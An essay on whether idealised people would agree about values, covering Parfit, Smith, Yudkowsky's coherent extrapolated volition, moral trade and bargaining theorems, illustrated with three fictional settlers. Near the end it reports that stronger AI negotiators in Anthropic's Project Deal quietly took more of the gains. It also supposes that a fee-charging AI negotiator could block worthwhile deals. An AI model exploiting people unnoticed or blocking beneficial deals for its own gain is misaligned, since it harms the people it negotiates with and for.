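The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that moral questions have true answers. In *On What Matters* (2011), he claimed that nearly everyone would have similar beliefs about what matters if they all knew the relevant non-moral facts, used the same moral concepts, understood the arguments and reflected on them carefully, and were free of distorting influences such as self-interest. Disagreement worried Parfit because, if careful thinkers never came to agree, it would be hard to believe that there were moral truths to find.

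Parfit's best-known evidence came from moral theory. He argued, as Baumann explains, that the best versions of three rival traditions agree about which acts are right and wrong. Kantians look for principles that everyone could will to be universal laws. Contractualists look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Consequentialists, in the version Parfit used, look for principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. All three would condemn a factory owner who dumps poison into a river to save money. Parfit compared their followers to people climbing the same mountain from different sides.

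However, Parfit chose and revised the versions that agree, and he left out the kind of consequentialism on which people should always do whichever single act has the best results. Baumann also notes a parallel with science, where rival theories may fit the same evidence but explain it in incompatible ways. Philosophers have traditionally used that possibility to argue against realism, so the agreement Parfit found might undermine the case for the moral truths he wanted to defend. This would not matter much to the settlers, who need to want the same plan but could want it for different reasons. A more serious problem for them is that theories of right and wrong acts may permit several of their plans. Ana and Ben could agree that leaving the valley wild and building there are both morally permissible, and still want different plans.

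The conditions in Parfit's claim also make it hard to test. No real person meets them all, and if two people who seemed to meet them disagreed, Parfit could suspect that something had distorted one person's judgement.

Michael Smith made convergence even more important in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that you have a reason to do something if a fully rational version of you would want you to do it in your actual circumstances. He also thought that reasons are the same for everyone in the same circumstances, so statements about reasons can be true only if the desires of fully rational people converge. He thought we can have some confidence that they do, because moral argument had helped to end serious disagreements, such as those over slavery. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) argues that Smith justifies neither claim. If the first claim were true and desires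 did not converge, nobody would have a reason to do anything, even to get out of the way of a bus.

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith tried to explain how reasoning can criticise intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls that explanation wrong and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. Whether reasoning can criticise intrinsic desires is central to convergence, because if it could correct only people's choice of means, Ana would still want wild valleys and Ben pleasant experiences.

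History offers some support for Smith's confidence. Almost nobody now defends slavery, and Moorhouse and MacAskill report that the World Values Survey finds industrial societies tend to move from traditional values towards secular ones, and from a concern with survival towards self-expression. But people judge this trend by modern values, so naturally they see it as progress. The trend may also have causes other than better reasoning. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic. If liberal societies spread because they did better economically, the trend might stop once AI leaves human labour with no economic value.

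Moorhouse and MacAskill add that much past progress happened because mistreated people protested, went on strike and persuaded others. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot organise. Future digital minds might be designed never to complain. These are good reasons not to assume that the trend will continue indefinitely. Still, the arguments against slavery did expose real mistakes, including false beliefs about enslaved people and excuses that slave owners would never have accepted for their own enslavement. So history supports the hope that people would come to agree where their views depend on mistakes like these, but it doesn't show how many views do.

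### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the hope that wiser people would want the same world into a goal for a superintelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the machine should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act where those wishes agree. Programmers who gave it their own values instead might make their mistakes permanent. In a later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he imagines the ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence and suggests that they would have told it to provide glorious deaths in battle.

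In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition", what he would want if he knew where the diamond was, is to have box B. Extrapolating someone's volition means predicting such wishes from a detailed model of their mind. Yudkowsky would do this for everyone alive, asking what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up together for longer.

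The condition about the people we wish we were lets a person's ideals overrule some of their desires. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. A machine that could read his mind finds that Fred simply hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition. He includes the condition about growing up together because people shape one another, so fifty years of reflection alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to what someone would become among friends.

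Three things make a prediction less trustworthy. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when Fred might become either of two very different people. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when he would complain whether or not he got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the present Fred. He would readily agree with a short-distance wish, need a long education to see the point of a medium-distance one, and find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

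Wishes cohere when many people's volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and no strong opposition counters them. A firm, clear wish of 10% of humanity might therefore block a weak, muddled wish of 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to require more agreement to bring about something specific than to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks the machine shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Within days of writing these rules, he decided they might suit a finished world better than the machine's first version, which would mainly need to find out what people wanted to replace it with.

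Where wishes don't cohere, the machine should leave matters alone. Arbital's example is a machine that stops other AIs from killing everyone but has no policy on pizza toppings. If hardly anything cohered, the machine's makers should suspect that they had defined people's wishes badly. Yudkowsky would let them try a few plausible definitions, but not force an answer. They might find that "there is nothing which humanity can be said to 'want'", in which case the machine should shut down safely.

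He did expect some coherence. He thought the wishes of Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis would cancel out, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, would add up. But Chloe's wishes for Ben could come from love and still clash with Ben's own.

On the island, the machine would get rid of malaria. But if the settlers' idealised desires for the land still conflicted as much as their present ones, it would not choose among the four plans. Leaving a disagreement unsettled is harmless with pizza toppings, since everyone can order their own, but the settlers have only one island. They would still disagree about what to do with it, and if they did nothing, it would stay wild, which is Ana's plan.

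### Whose wishes, and what if they are bad ones

Somebody also has to decide whose volitions the machine extrapolates. Arbital proposes all living people, which leaves out animals and the dead. If living people would want to include chickens after enough reflection, the machine would find this out and include them, whereas including them from the start could make a mistake permanent. Arbital says the choice is also political, because "everyone alive" is a simple group for the people involved in a project to agree on. A commenter there doubts this, since a rich woman might want weight to depend on present influence, someone old-fashioned might want to count everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many might want to count future generations. Giving everyone equal weight would also reduce the influence of most of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

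People's idealised desires might also cohere on something terrible. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of people were selfish at heart, their idealised desires might be to exclude the other 20%, or to let anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings. He refuses to write a bill of rights into the machine, because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He would rely instead on an off switch, perhaps controlled by one trusted person who looks at the outcome and can only say yes or no. But he expects any good future to contain something that would horrify us, as the America of 2000 would have horrified most Americans of 1800, so the person at the switch would have to tell a moral catastrophe from moral progress they were not yet wise enough to recognise.

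Giving weight to strong minority wishes has its own danger, which Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with pointing out in a 2023 addition to the Arbital page. Suppose people's volitions bargain with one another, and if they fail to agree, one person chosen at random gets to decide everything. Suppose also that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, that anyone else would create a heaven for all, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99%, failing to agree is then worth

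0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

which is slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to let the 1% have every resource in return for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky accepted this as a decisive reason not to start the bargaining from a random dictator. The episode shows how a technical choice about combining idealised desires could matter as much as the desires themselves.

### Why careful thinkers might still disagree

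John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that reasonable people can disagree even when nobody is ignorant, selfish or careless. He called the causes "the burdens of judgement". Evidence is often complex and conflicting, people give different weight to the same considerations, concepts are vague in hard cases, and each person's experience shapes how they judge. Two honest magistrates might agree on every fact about a boy who stole a car. One, who grew up among boys like him, may think he deserves another chance, while the other, who has spent twenty years talking to victims, may not.

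A superintelligence could lift some of these burdens by sorting out the evidence, and perhaps even by letting each magistrate experience the other's life. But it may not be able to tell them how much weight to give to mercy. Rawls was explaining why people with limited time and experience disagree in free societies, so his argument doesn't show that people without those limits would also disagree.

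Some philosophers have therefore imagined people who have no such limits and still want strange things. Allan Gibbard described a woman who would rather starve to death than be plump, and whose desires are consistent and survive any amount of information. Sharon Street calls such characters "ideally coherent eccentrics". One of her examples, originally Parfit's, is a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this obviously irrational. Street replies that if we imagine in detail a man who really had such desires, he need not be making any mistake by his own standards.

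Gilbert Harman challenged Smith with a more realistic example, that of a successful criminal who sees no reason not to harm his victims. Smith answered that this criminal is intellectually arrogant because he ignores what nearly everyone else thinks. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this answer is inadequate. Smith's condition requires every fully rational person to agree, but a criminal could listen humbly to everyone's arguments and still want to rob them.

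These examples count strongly against Smith, since even one coherent eccentric would refute him. They matter less if we only want to know whether most people would agree, because hardly anyone is indifferent to what happens to them on Tuesdays. Chloe's case is harder to set aside, since millions of people have had desires like hers.

### A truth that moves nobody, or no single truth to find

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill write that convergence could lead to a good future if most people with power came to share an accurate view of what is good and wanted to act on it. They argue that this is unlikely whether or not moral truth is independent of anyone's attitudes, as moral realists believe.

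If moral realism is correct, careful thinkers might well discover the moral truth, but it could strike most people as weird or even alien. How people respond to it would depend on how moral beliefs are connected to motives. If believing that something is wrong always makes a person more reluctant to do it, people who suspect that the truth will be inconvenient may prefer not to learn it, as some avoid hearing how much they ought to give to charity. If people can hold a moral belief without any motive to act on it, they may accept the truth and carry on as before, like people who agree that they ought to give to charity but don't.

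Greater wealth might make it easier to act on moral beliefs, since someone who already has everything gives up little by helping others. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this argument has some merit, but they note that billionaires now hold about $16 trillion, which might bring in $800 billion a year, and give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Many people also want particular good things without wanting to do whatever turns out to be best. For example, a woman devoted to helping the poor may have no interest in hearing that she should help insects instead.

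If realism is false, the correct view may be whatever a person's own idealised desires favour. Morality would then be closer to what people already want, but there would be no single correct view for everyone to converge on. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that ethics would then leave open too many questions that reflection could settle in many different ways. Suppose Ana and Ben both became utilitarians who cared only about pleasure. They would still have to decide what pleasure is, what sizes and types of brain produce it most efficiently, and which of countless possible experiences are best, when nobody has ever had most of them. If they also valued other goods, such as knowledge or wild valleys, they would have to decide how much each good is worth relative to the others.

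People may also reflect in different ways. Ana may trust her reactions to particular cases, while Ben may drop any reaction that doesn't fit a simple theory. They may disagree about which arguments are persuasive and how far they should let reflection move them from their original views. An objectively correct method would settle this, but people who doubt that there are objective moral truths have little reason to believe in one. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people are extremely unlikely to agree on all these questions.

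This argument is convincing if two people must agree on every detail. Moorhouse and MacAskill need nearly that much agreement because they believe small differences in values could make each person lose most of what they care about. Ana and Ben might need less, since they could disagree about the exact worth of a forest and still both prefer a world with plenty of forests and cities to the one we have now.

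Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare moral reflection to walking to explain why present agreement may not last. People who start from the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. Two people whose directions differ by one degree are about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. People have done very little moral reflection so far, which may be the main reason they agree. An AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years, and some people might also change their own minds and bodies in the process.

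Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as at least partly a random walk, a series of chance steps, so views that start close together tend to drift apart. But if reflection is more like always walking downhill in a valley, people would reach the same views wherever they started. The dispute is about which comparison is accurate, so the comparisons themselves can't settle it.

### A simulation of people reflecting alone

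One way to investigate this is to specify how people reflect and see where that leads. Philosophers often use a method called reflective equilibrium, in which you adjust your principles and your judgements about particular cases until they fit together. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Ergo, 2023), Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated ten agents who each use this method on their own.

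A case in the model is a list of five yes-or-no features, which makes 32 possible cases. If the question were when someone may take another person's food, the features might include whether the taker is starving and whether the owner is rich. An agent's rule has a central case and a tolerance, which is the number of features in which a case can differ from the central one and still be accepted. Some cases also come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them.

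The agents go through the cases one at a time. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, an agent can move the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or put the case aside for later. Most agents have one strategy that they use at least 90% of the time, while others choose at random. Once an agent accepts or rejects a case, the verdict is final, and any later change to the rule must be consistent with it. Every agent always reaches an equilibrium in which its rule fits all its verdicts.

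Suppose Ana and Ben start with the same rule, which accepts cases that differ from the central one in at most one feature. Both consider a case that differs in two and have the intuition that they should accept it. Ana raises her tolerance to two features, so her rule now accepts 16 of the 32 cases. Ben moves his central case one feature closer to the new case, so his rule still accepts only six. They shared a rule and an intuition, and neither made a mistake, but they now disagree about at least ten cases.

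When the ten agents began with different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Starting with the same rule helped, but they still drifted apart. They drifted further when they had more intuitions, because each conflict was another chance to choose differently. Ranking the features in the same order of importance made only a small difference. When the agents shared a starting rule, a strategy, a ranking of features, a number of intuitions and an order of cases, they often reached just a few equilibria. Baumgaertner and Lassiter found that agreement wasn't guaranteed even then, and they think it very unlikely that real people would share so much.

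They also tested whether agents were more likely to agree if their intuitions followed a pattern, so that they felt they should accept a case only if it had one particular feature. The pattern helped when agents had intuitions about at most about a tenth of the cases, but made no noticeable difference when they had intuitions about more. Agents who disagreed were usually not close to agreeing.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter say their simplifications make it easier for each agent to reach an equilibrium, so real people should do no better. It is less clear that the simplifications also make it easier for agents to agree with one another. No agent can reconsider a verdict, so an early accident affects everything that follows, whereas a real person can decide twenty years later that she was wrong about her first case. The agents also never talk to one another. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that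 the agents would agree much sooner if they did, as judges do when they follow earlier rulings. But agents who agree because they copy an influential neighbour have not each discovered the same answer. The model does show that people can share a starting point, reason without error and still disagree, which counts against the idea that people would agree if they made no mistakes.

### Progress without agreement

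Some researchers would stop expecting convergence. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, argue in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* that much thinking about AI safety relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence". This is the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with the same values. They consider it optional, like Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They also think it doubtful, because many disagreements persist among people who have plenty of education, information and time.

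Their alternative borrows an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought of moral progress as sewing a quilt of many colours rather than seeing a deep truth more clearly. Communities with different values are the patches, and laws, customs and habits of compromise are the stitches. Members of opposing parties can pass laws together without agreeing on what is good, if they follow the legislature's rules. For AI, Leibo and colleagues recommend systems that know the setting they work in well, follow norms that each community can shape within wider limits, keep learning from people's approval and disapproval, and answer to several overlapping authorities instead of one.

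On the island, this would mean working on boundaries, courts and manners instead of searching for a plan that wiser settlers would all choose. That seems sensible whether or not the settlers would eventually agree, because they have to live together in the meantime. Leibo and colleagues go further than they need to when they say that standards of factual evidence depend on culture just as other norms do. The settlers could agree on how to test whether a well is poisoned and still disagree forever about who should own it.

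The main objection to the quilt view is that it offers no grounds for criticising a stable settlement. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a society can be stable because people accept its procedures as legitimate, because they fear punishment, or because an arrangement has lasted so long. One of their examples is the federal government's enforcement of desegregation in the United States after 1954. Their account explains how a law could hold when many white Southerners hated it. But segregation had also been a stable settlement for decades, with its own laws and customs. To call its end progress, we need a standard other than stability.

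Leibo and colleagues call their view pragmatism and deny that it is relativism. They argue that people can study rigorously how societies learn and manage conflict, even if the content of norms varies. They also accept widely shared condemnations of acts such as war crimes, because these help to protect coexistence. They can therefore criticise an arrangement that leads to violence or lets one group dominate the rest. But this criticism relies on the value of peaceful coexistence, which Chloe ranks below righteousness. Relying on coexistence also gives them weaker grounds for objecting to an injustice that is peaceful. Suppose the settlers adopted the Congregation, and a century later Ben's great-grandchildren lived peacefully under its rule, meeting the standard of coexistence, but obeyed without complaint only because they had never heard of any other life.

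### Whether an idealised self has any authority

Even if a superintelligence found that the idealised Ana, Ben and Chloe all prefer the City, the actual Chloe would still hate it, and she might ask why she should care what this other, idealised woman wants.

Fred's case is easy, since he asked for box A only because he wanted the diamond, and giving him box B serves that desire. Smith's theory extends this to every case by making your reasons depend on what your fully rational self would want for you. Copp (1997) argues in *Belief, reason, and motivation* that this is false, and *Swimming Upstream* also rejects Smith's attempt to explain reasons in terms of ideal rationality.

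The two selves can need different things. In Gary Watson's example, a man who has just lost a game of squash is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. A calmer, more rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. If the real man walked over, he would lose his temper, so he had better leave. Smith can deal with this because he asks what the rational self, as an adviser, would want the angry man to do, not what the rational self would do in his place.

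A perfected self might find its original so limited and hopeless that it would recommend death. A commenter on the Arbital page attributes this objection to theories that use an idealised self as an adviser to Sobel, and suggests giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the original could acquire with enough time. The adviser would then see the original as misinformed and would know how to help. This is reasonable, but it limits how far idealisation can go.

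Moorhouse and MacAskill give a gentler example in the Forethought essay. You are about to buy your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after countless years of reflection you would no longer see why your partner should matter more to you than anyone else. Most people would still buy the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that the reflective self could always persuade you, and compare the attempt to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. They expect many people to want advice only within limits, as politicians do when they choose advisers who share their outlook. Chloe might welcome a machine that helped her understand scripture but refuse one that treated scripture as open to question.

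Yudkowsky says that humanity's extrapolated volition would have no moral authority, and that he would have no obligation to change his own opinions to match it. He thinks that between friends, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter, because people are bad at predicting one another's wishes and too fond of interfering for other people's good. But he would let a machine overrule a person's present wish when their future self would predictably be horrified by it, because he sees little difference between killing someone with a bullet and killing them by granting a foolish wish.

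The idea of distance suggests that an idealised self might have some authority over a person when it is close to who she is now. If the machine can show Chloe a fact that changes her mind within an afternoon, she has as much reason to listen as Fred has to take box B. If she would need a thousand years of study to see the point, following her idealised self would mean trusting a stranger. She might still do so if she strongly wished to become wiser, as a student may trust a teacher before understanding the lesson, but that would be her choice. If the idealised Ana and Ben preferred the City but the idealised Chloe didn't, Chloe would have no more reason to accept it than she has to accept being outvoted today.

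Ben may be pleased to hear that a wiser Chloe would lose her faith. But if the machine reported that a wiser Ben would find faith, he might want to hear the reasons before moving into the Congregation, and stay in his city if they didn't persuade him. In that case, he can hardly expect Chloe to give up her faith on the machine's report alone.

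## Bargains between people who still disagree

Chloe and Ben can make a deal without agreeing about God. People who want different things trade every day, and some trades are possible only because the two sides have different moral views. Ord calls these moral trades in *Moral Trade* (2015).

In Ord's first example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants farm animals to suffer less. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to charities that help people in poor countries. He eats meat because it is slightly more convenient, and he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Victoria cares about poverty, but not enough to give that much without the deal. For a modest sum, she roughly doubles the good she does for animals. Paul gives up very little, and several hundred dollars a year goes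 to a cause he thinks is important. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's moral views.

People can trade even when they want opposite outcomes for the same bill. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity fighting a bill, and her co-worker Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity that supports it. An onlooker points out that the two gifts will roughly cancel out and suggests that they both give to Oxfam instead, which they both admire. They agree. The deal could work even if each thought their own side spent its money twice as well as the other. Rebecca would then value the two original gifts together at $500 to her cause, and she would still prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if she thought a dollar to Oxfam did more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her gun rights charity.

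A trade has to be better than no trade by both people's standards. Ord imagines two friends who usually spend Sunday afternoon working separately on different good causes. They would achieve much more together, but each thinks joining the other's project would be slightly worse than carrying on alone. If they have only one Sunday, they could toss a coin to choose the project. Each might think an even chance of getting help with their own project was worth the risk of working on the other's. Alternatively, the friend whose project they chose could redirect some of his donations to the other's favourite charity.

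A moral trade needs to improve the world only by the standards of the people who make it. In the American presidential election of 2000, websites helped supporters of Al Gore in safe states swap votes with supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested ones. Nader needed 5% of the national vote, from any state, to qualify for federal funding, while Gore needed votes in the contested states. Both sides could expect to gain, but George W. Bush's supporters had no say and would have thought the outcome worse. Ord thinks such harms are very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views trade, because many trades will also please outsiders.

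### Whether each side can trust the other

Victoria can't watch Paul eat every meal. Ord calls this a problem of factual trust, and it has familiar remedies. Friends may simply believe each other. Strangers can ask to see receipts for donations, or each can deposit money that they will lose if they break the agreement.

A person's moral theory can also affect how far others trust them. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, someone should break a promise to pay if nobody could enforce it, their reputation would not suffer, and the money would do more good elsewhere. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is always wrong is a safer partner.

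Victoria also needs to know that Paul would not have become a vegetarian anyway, and Paul needs to know that she would not have donated anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust and considers it much harder to establish. A contract can't help, because a court can't check what Paul would have eaten without the deal. Paul himself may not know what he would have chosen five years from now. Ordinary trade rarely has this problem, since buyers seldom suspect that a seller would otherwise have given the goods away. Ord thinks moral trades work best over short periods, such as a year, and between people who trust each other's honest guesses.

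These difficulties may help explain why moral trade is rare, but there have also been legal obstacles. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to match donations to the Republicans with donations to the Democrats and send both to charity. Its founder asked the Federal Election Commission whether the scheme was legal, and the commissioners split three to three. The site closed before making any trades.

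### A day of rest

Suppose the settlers will adopt the Split unless all three agree on something else. Ana and Ben would rather have the Hidden City, with his city underground and her forest above it, but Chloe likes it no better than the Split, so she has no reason to agree. Ana and Ben offer to add a weekly day of rest, when nobody on the island will build, trade or run machines. Chloe would like them to pray as well, but they will only promise to be quiet.

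| | The Split | Hidden City | Hidden City with a day of rest | Congregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben | 7 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Chloe | 3 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

All three prefer the new plan to the Split, so it is a Pareto improvement. It would also beat each of the four original plans in a majority vote. Its total of 22 is the highest so far, and it stays the highest even if Chloe's feelings are twice as strong as the others'. But Chloe would still rather have the Congregation, and Ana and Ben would rather have the Hidden City without the day of rest.

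Chloe might wonder whether a sabbath is worth anything if two of the three people keeping it are only honouring a bargain. Ord considers a similar worry about virtue ethics, which judges actions partly by the character they express. He answers with Aristotle's view that people become just by first doing what is just, even for the wrong reasons. Chloe could hope that years of quiet sabbaths would make Ben more devout, even if Ben agreed to the plan because he was sure they wouldn't.

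### When trade has much to offer

Ana and Ben give up little by agreeing to the day of rest, partly because they both have uses for it. Ana likes a quiet forest, and Ben's builders need a day off. In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill call something that serves two moral views at once a "hybrid good". They imagine one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. If the groups divided the world's resources, each could use only its own share. If they instead used all the resources to create a society of people who were both very blissful and very wise, each group might get nearly everything it wanted.

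People can also gain a lot from trade when they care about different places, as with the division between near and distant resources, or about different times. A group that wants to help people alive today could take its resources now, while a more patient group waits for a larger share. Groups with different attitudes to risk can trade too. It may be impossible to know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, so a cautious group could leave that galaxy to a bolder one and take something more certain.

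People gain less from bargaining when they want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both value worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Annie may gain more from trading with Claudia, even though her values seem closer to Bob's, because no act of worship honours both gods, while Claudia may not want the things Annie needs for worship. If Ben had belonged to a rival faith that required everyone to work on Chloe's sabbath and rest the next day, the settlers would have had to give up more to make their deal.

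This makes trade least useful for people who value every extra galaxy as much as the last, who would also be the most willing to fight over great wealth. If two such groups disagree about the best use of a galaxy, Moorhouse and MacAskill think a compromise is unlikely to give either much more than it could get from its own share. Trade helps most when satisfying at least one side takes few resources. For example, if most people cared little about the welfare of digital minds and could improve it at low cost, a minority who cared a great deal could pay the majority to do so.

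### What machines could add

Many good trades never happen because nobody thinks of them or because arranging them would be too much trouble. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent delegates to have ample time to search for deals, and expect negotiating to take very little effort compared with the gains. Ord suggests that donors to opposing charities could each state a limit and a rate of exchange, such as giving up to $6,000 but cancelling each dollar against 80 cents for the other side. Software could match these offers automatically, much as a stock exchange does. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think superintelligence could make contracts that nobody can break. Such contracts would solve the problem of factual trust, but they would not by themselves show what Paul would have eaten without the deal.

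Anthropic tested AI negotiation on a small scale in *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace at its San Francisco office where AI agents bought and sold employees' belongings for them. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, agents for 69 people made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. Some people had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus earned an average of $2.68 more per item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, which are substantial differences when the average deal was worth about $22. Participants with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage.

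The experiment shows that machines can already negotiate routine deals, though finding a buyer for a colleague's old bicycle is much easier than finding a day of rest that suits three people with different ideas of a good life. It also shows that a better negotiator can take more of the gain without the other side realising. If Ana could afford a better agent than Chloe, the settlers might reach a deal sooner, but it might not include a day of rest.

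### Why some good deals fail

Even tireless negotiators could still fail to reach a deal, because people have reasons to hide what they want. Paul could exaggerate his love of steak and hold out for 2% of Victoria's income, while Victoria could pretend that even 1% was too much. If both exaggerated too far, they might miss a deal that would have pleased them both.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this problem is very general. They considered a seller with one object and a single possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only how likely various values are for the other. The two ranges of possible values overlap, and every value within each range is possible. An ideal trading scheme would meet four conditions:

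1. Each person does best by reporting their value honestly, if the other does too.
2. Nobody expects to lose by taking part, whatever the object is worth to them.
3. No outsider contributes money.
4. The object changes hands whenever it is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, and never when it is worth less.

No scheme meets all four. This includes haggling, because any haggling could be replaced by a scheme in which both people report their true values and get the outcome they would have reached by haggling. A buyer who admits to wanting something badly can expect to pay more for it, so the scheme has to let the buyer keep enough of the gain to make honesty worthwhile, and it has to do the same for the seller. Over all the trades that ought to happen, these two rewards add up to more than the total gain from trading.

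In the standard example, each person's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose Ana has a boat that Ben wants, and that 1 stands for 100 coins. The best workable scheme makes a trade only when Ben's value exceeds Ana's by at least a quarter, or 25 coins. One way to achieve this is for each of them to write down a price. If Ben's price is at least as high as Ana's, he buys the boat for the average of the two. Each has a reason to shade the price, and when both do so as well as they can, they write down:

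Ana's price = ⅔ × her value + ¼

Ben's price = ⅔ × his value + 1⁄12

If the boat is worth 50 coins to Ana and 70 to Ben, she asks for about 58 and he offers 55. They don't trade, although a price of 60 would have left each 10 coins better off.

If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be 1/6, counting pairs of values with nothing to gain as zero. The best workable scheme achieves 9/64, about 84% of that. It misses about 44% of the worthwhile trades, but those are the ones with the least to gain. An outsider could make every worthwhile trade happen by paying a subsidy, but the subsidy would have to average at least 1/6, as much as the trades would produce in gains.

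A company that ran the only marketplace might do worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that a profit-maximizing broker would arrange a trade only when Ben's value exceeded Ana's by at least half. Those trades would produce only half of the possible gains, and the broker would take some of those gains. An AI negotiator that charged for its services could have the same reason to prevent worthwhile deals.

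For other patterns of values, the best workable scheme may capture less than 84%. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that it always captures at least half of the possible gains, but in some cases barely more. Having more traders helps. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) describes a simple scheme that gives up at most the least valuable of the profitable trades, so it keeps at least 1 − 1/*k* of the possible gains when there are *k* profitable trades, or at least 95% when there are 20. Private information is therefore a smaller obstacle in a large market for moral trades than in a dispute between two faiths over one hill.

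### Whether machines could prove what people want

The theorem assumes that nobody can prove what an object is worth to them. If Ben could prove what the boat is worth to him, he might have to, because Ana would draw conclusions from his silence. If it were worth very little to him, he would prove this to get a low price, so Ana would take silence to mean that it was worth more. Ben would then also want to prove his value if it were the next lowest, and so on. He would have nothing to gain by speaking only if his value were the highest.

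But people may have other reasons to keep a secret. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) discusses two countries close to war over territory. The second country's army is strong, but the first doubts it and offers too little land. The second could prove its strength by letting in inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point, which the first country could then attack. So it keeps the inspectors out, and the countries go to war even though both could have done better by dividing the land.

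In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side acts through a computer program that the other side can examine. A program could be written to reveal its side's secret only to a program committed to doing the same and keeping to the agreed division. A side whose program had any other plan would learn nothing and be penalized. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can reach any possible outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could expect if the others were punishing it. These include outcomes in which every worthwhile trade takes place, so machines with these abilities could escape the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite found.

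DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that current systems could not do this. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing one's strategy or source code may be impractical. With people there is a further difficulty, because Ben's values are in his head, not in his program. If he tells his program that the boat is worth 40 coins to him when it is worth 70, the program can prove only that he told it 40. To check that figure, a machine would have to read Ben's mind or know him well enough to predict what he would pay. He may prefer to lose a few good deals rather than allow that.

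But the machine may not need to know everything. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, studied a related problem in which honesty must be each person's best choice whatever the others do. In one example, two neighbours disagree about a boundary and can pay each other to accept a settlement. A scheme can find the best settlement and leave neither worse off if somebody knows the most they could gain between them to within a factor of two. That person doesn't need to know beforehand who would gain or which settlement is best. With three people, the estimate must be closer, with its lower limit at least two thirds of its upper limit. Some money may also have to leave the group. If the neighbours insist on keeping all of it, somebody must know the most they could gain between them exactly.

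### What happens without a deal

Binding commitments make many bargains possible but don't determine which one people will choose. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues proved in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* that when two people can make commitments that depend on each other's, they can reach any possible outcome that gives each at least what they could secure alone. These outcomes could include one deal that gives Ana nearly all the gain and another that gives nearly all of it to Ben.

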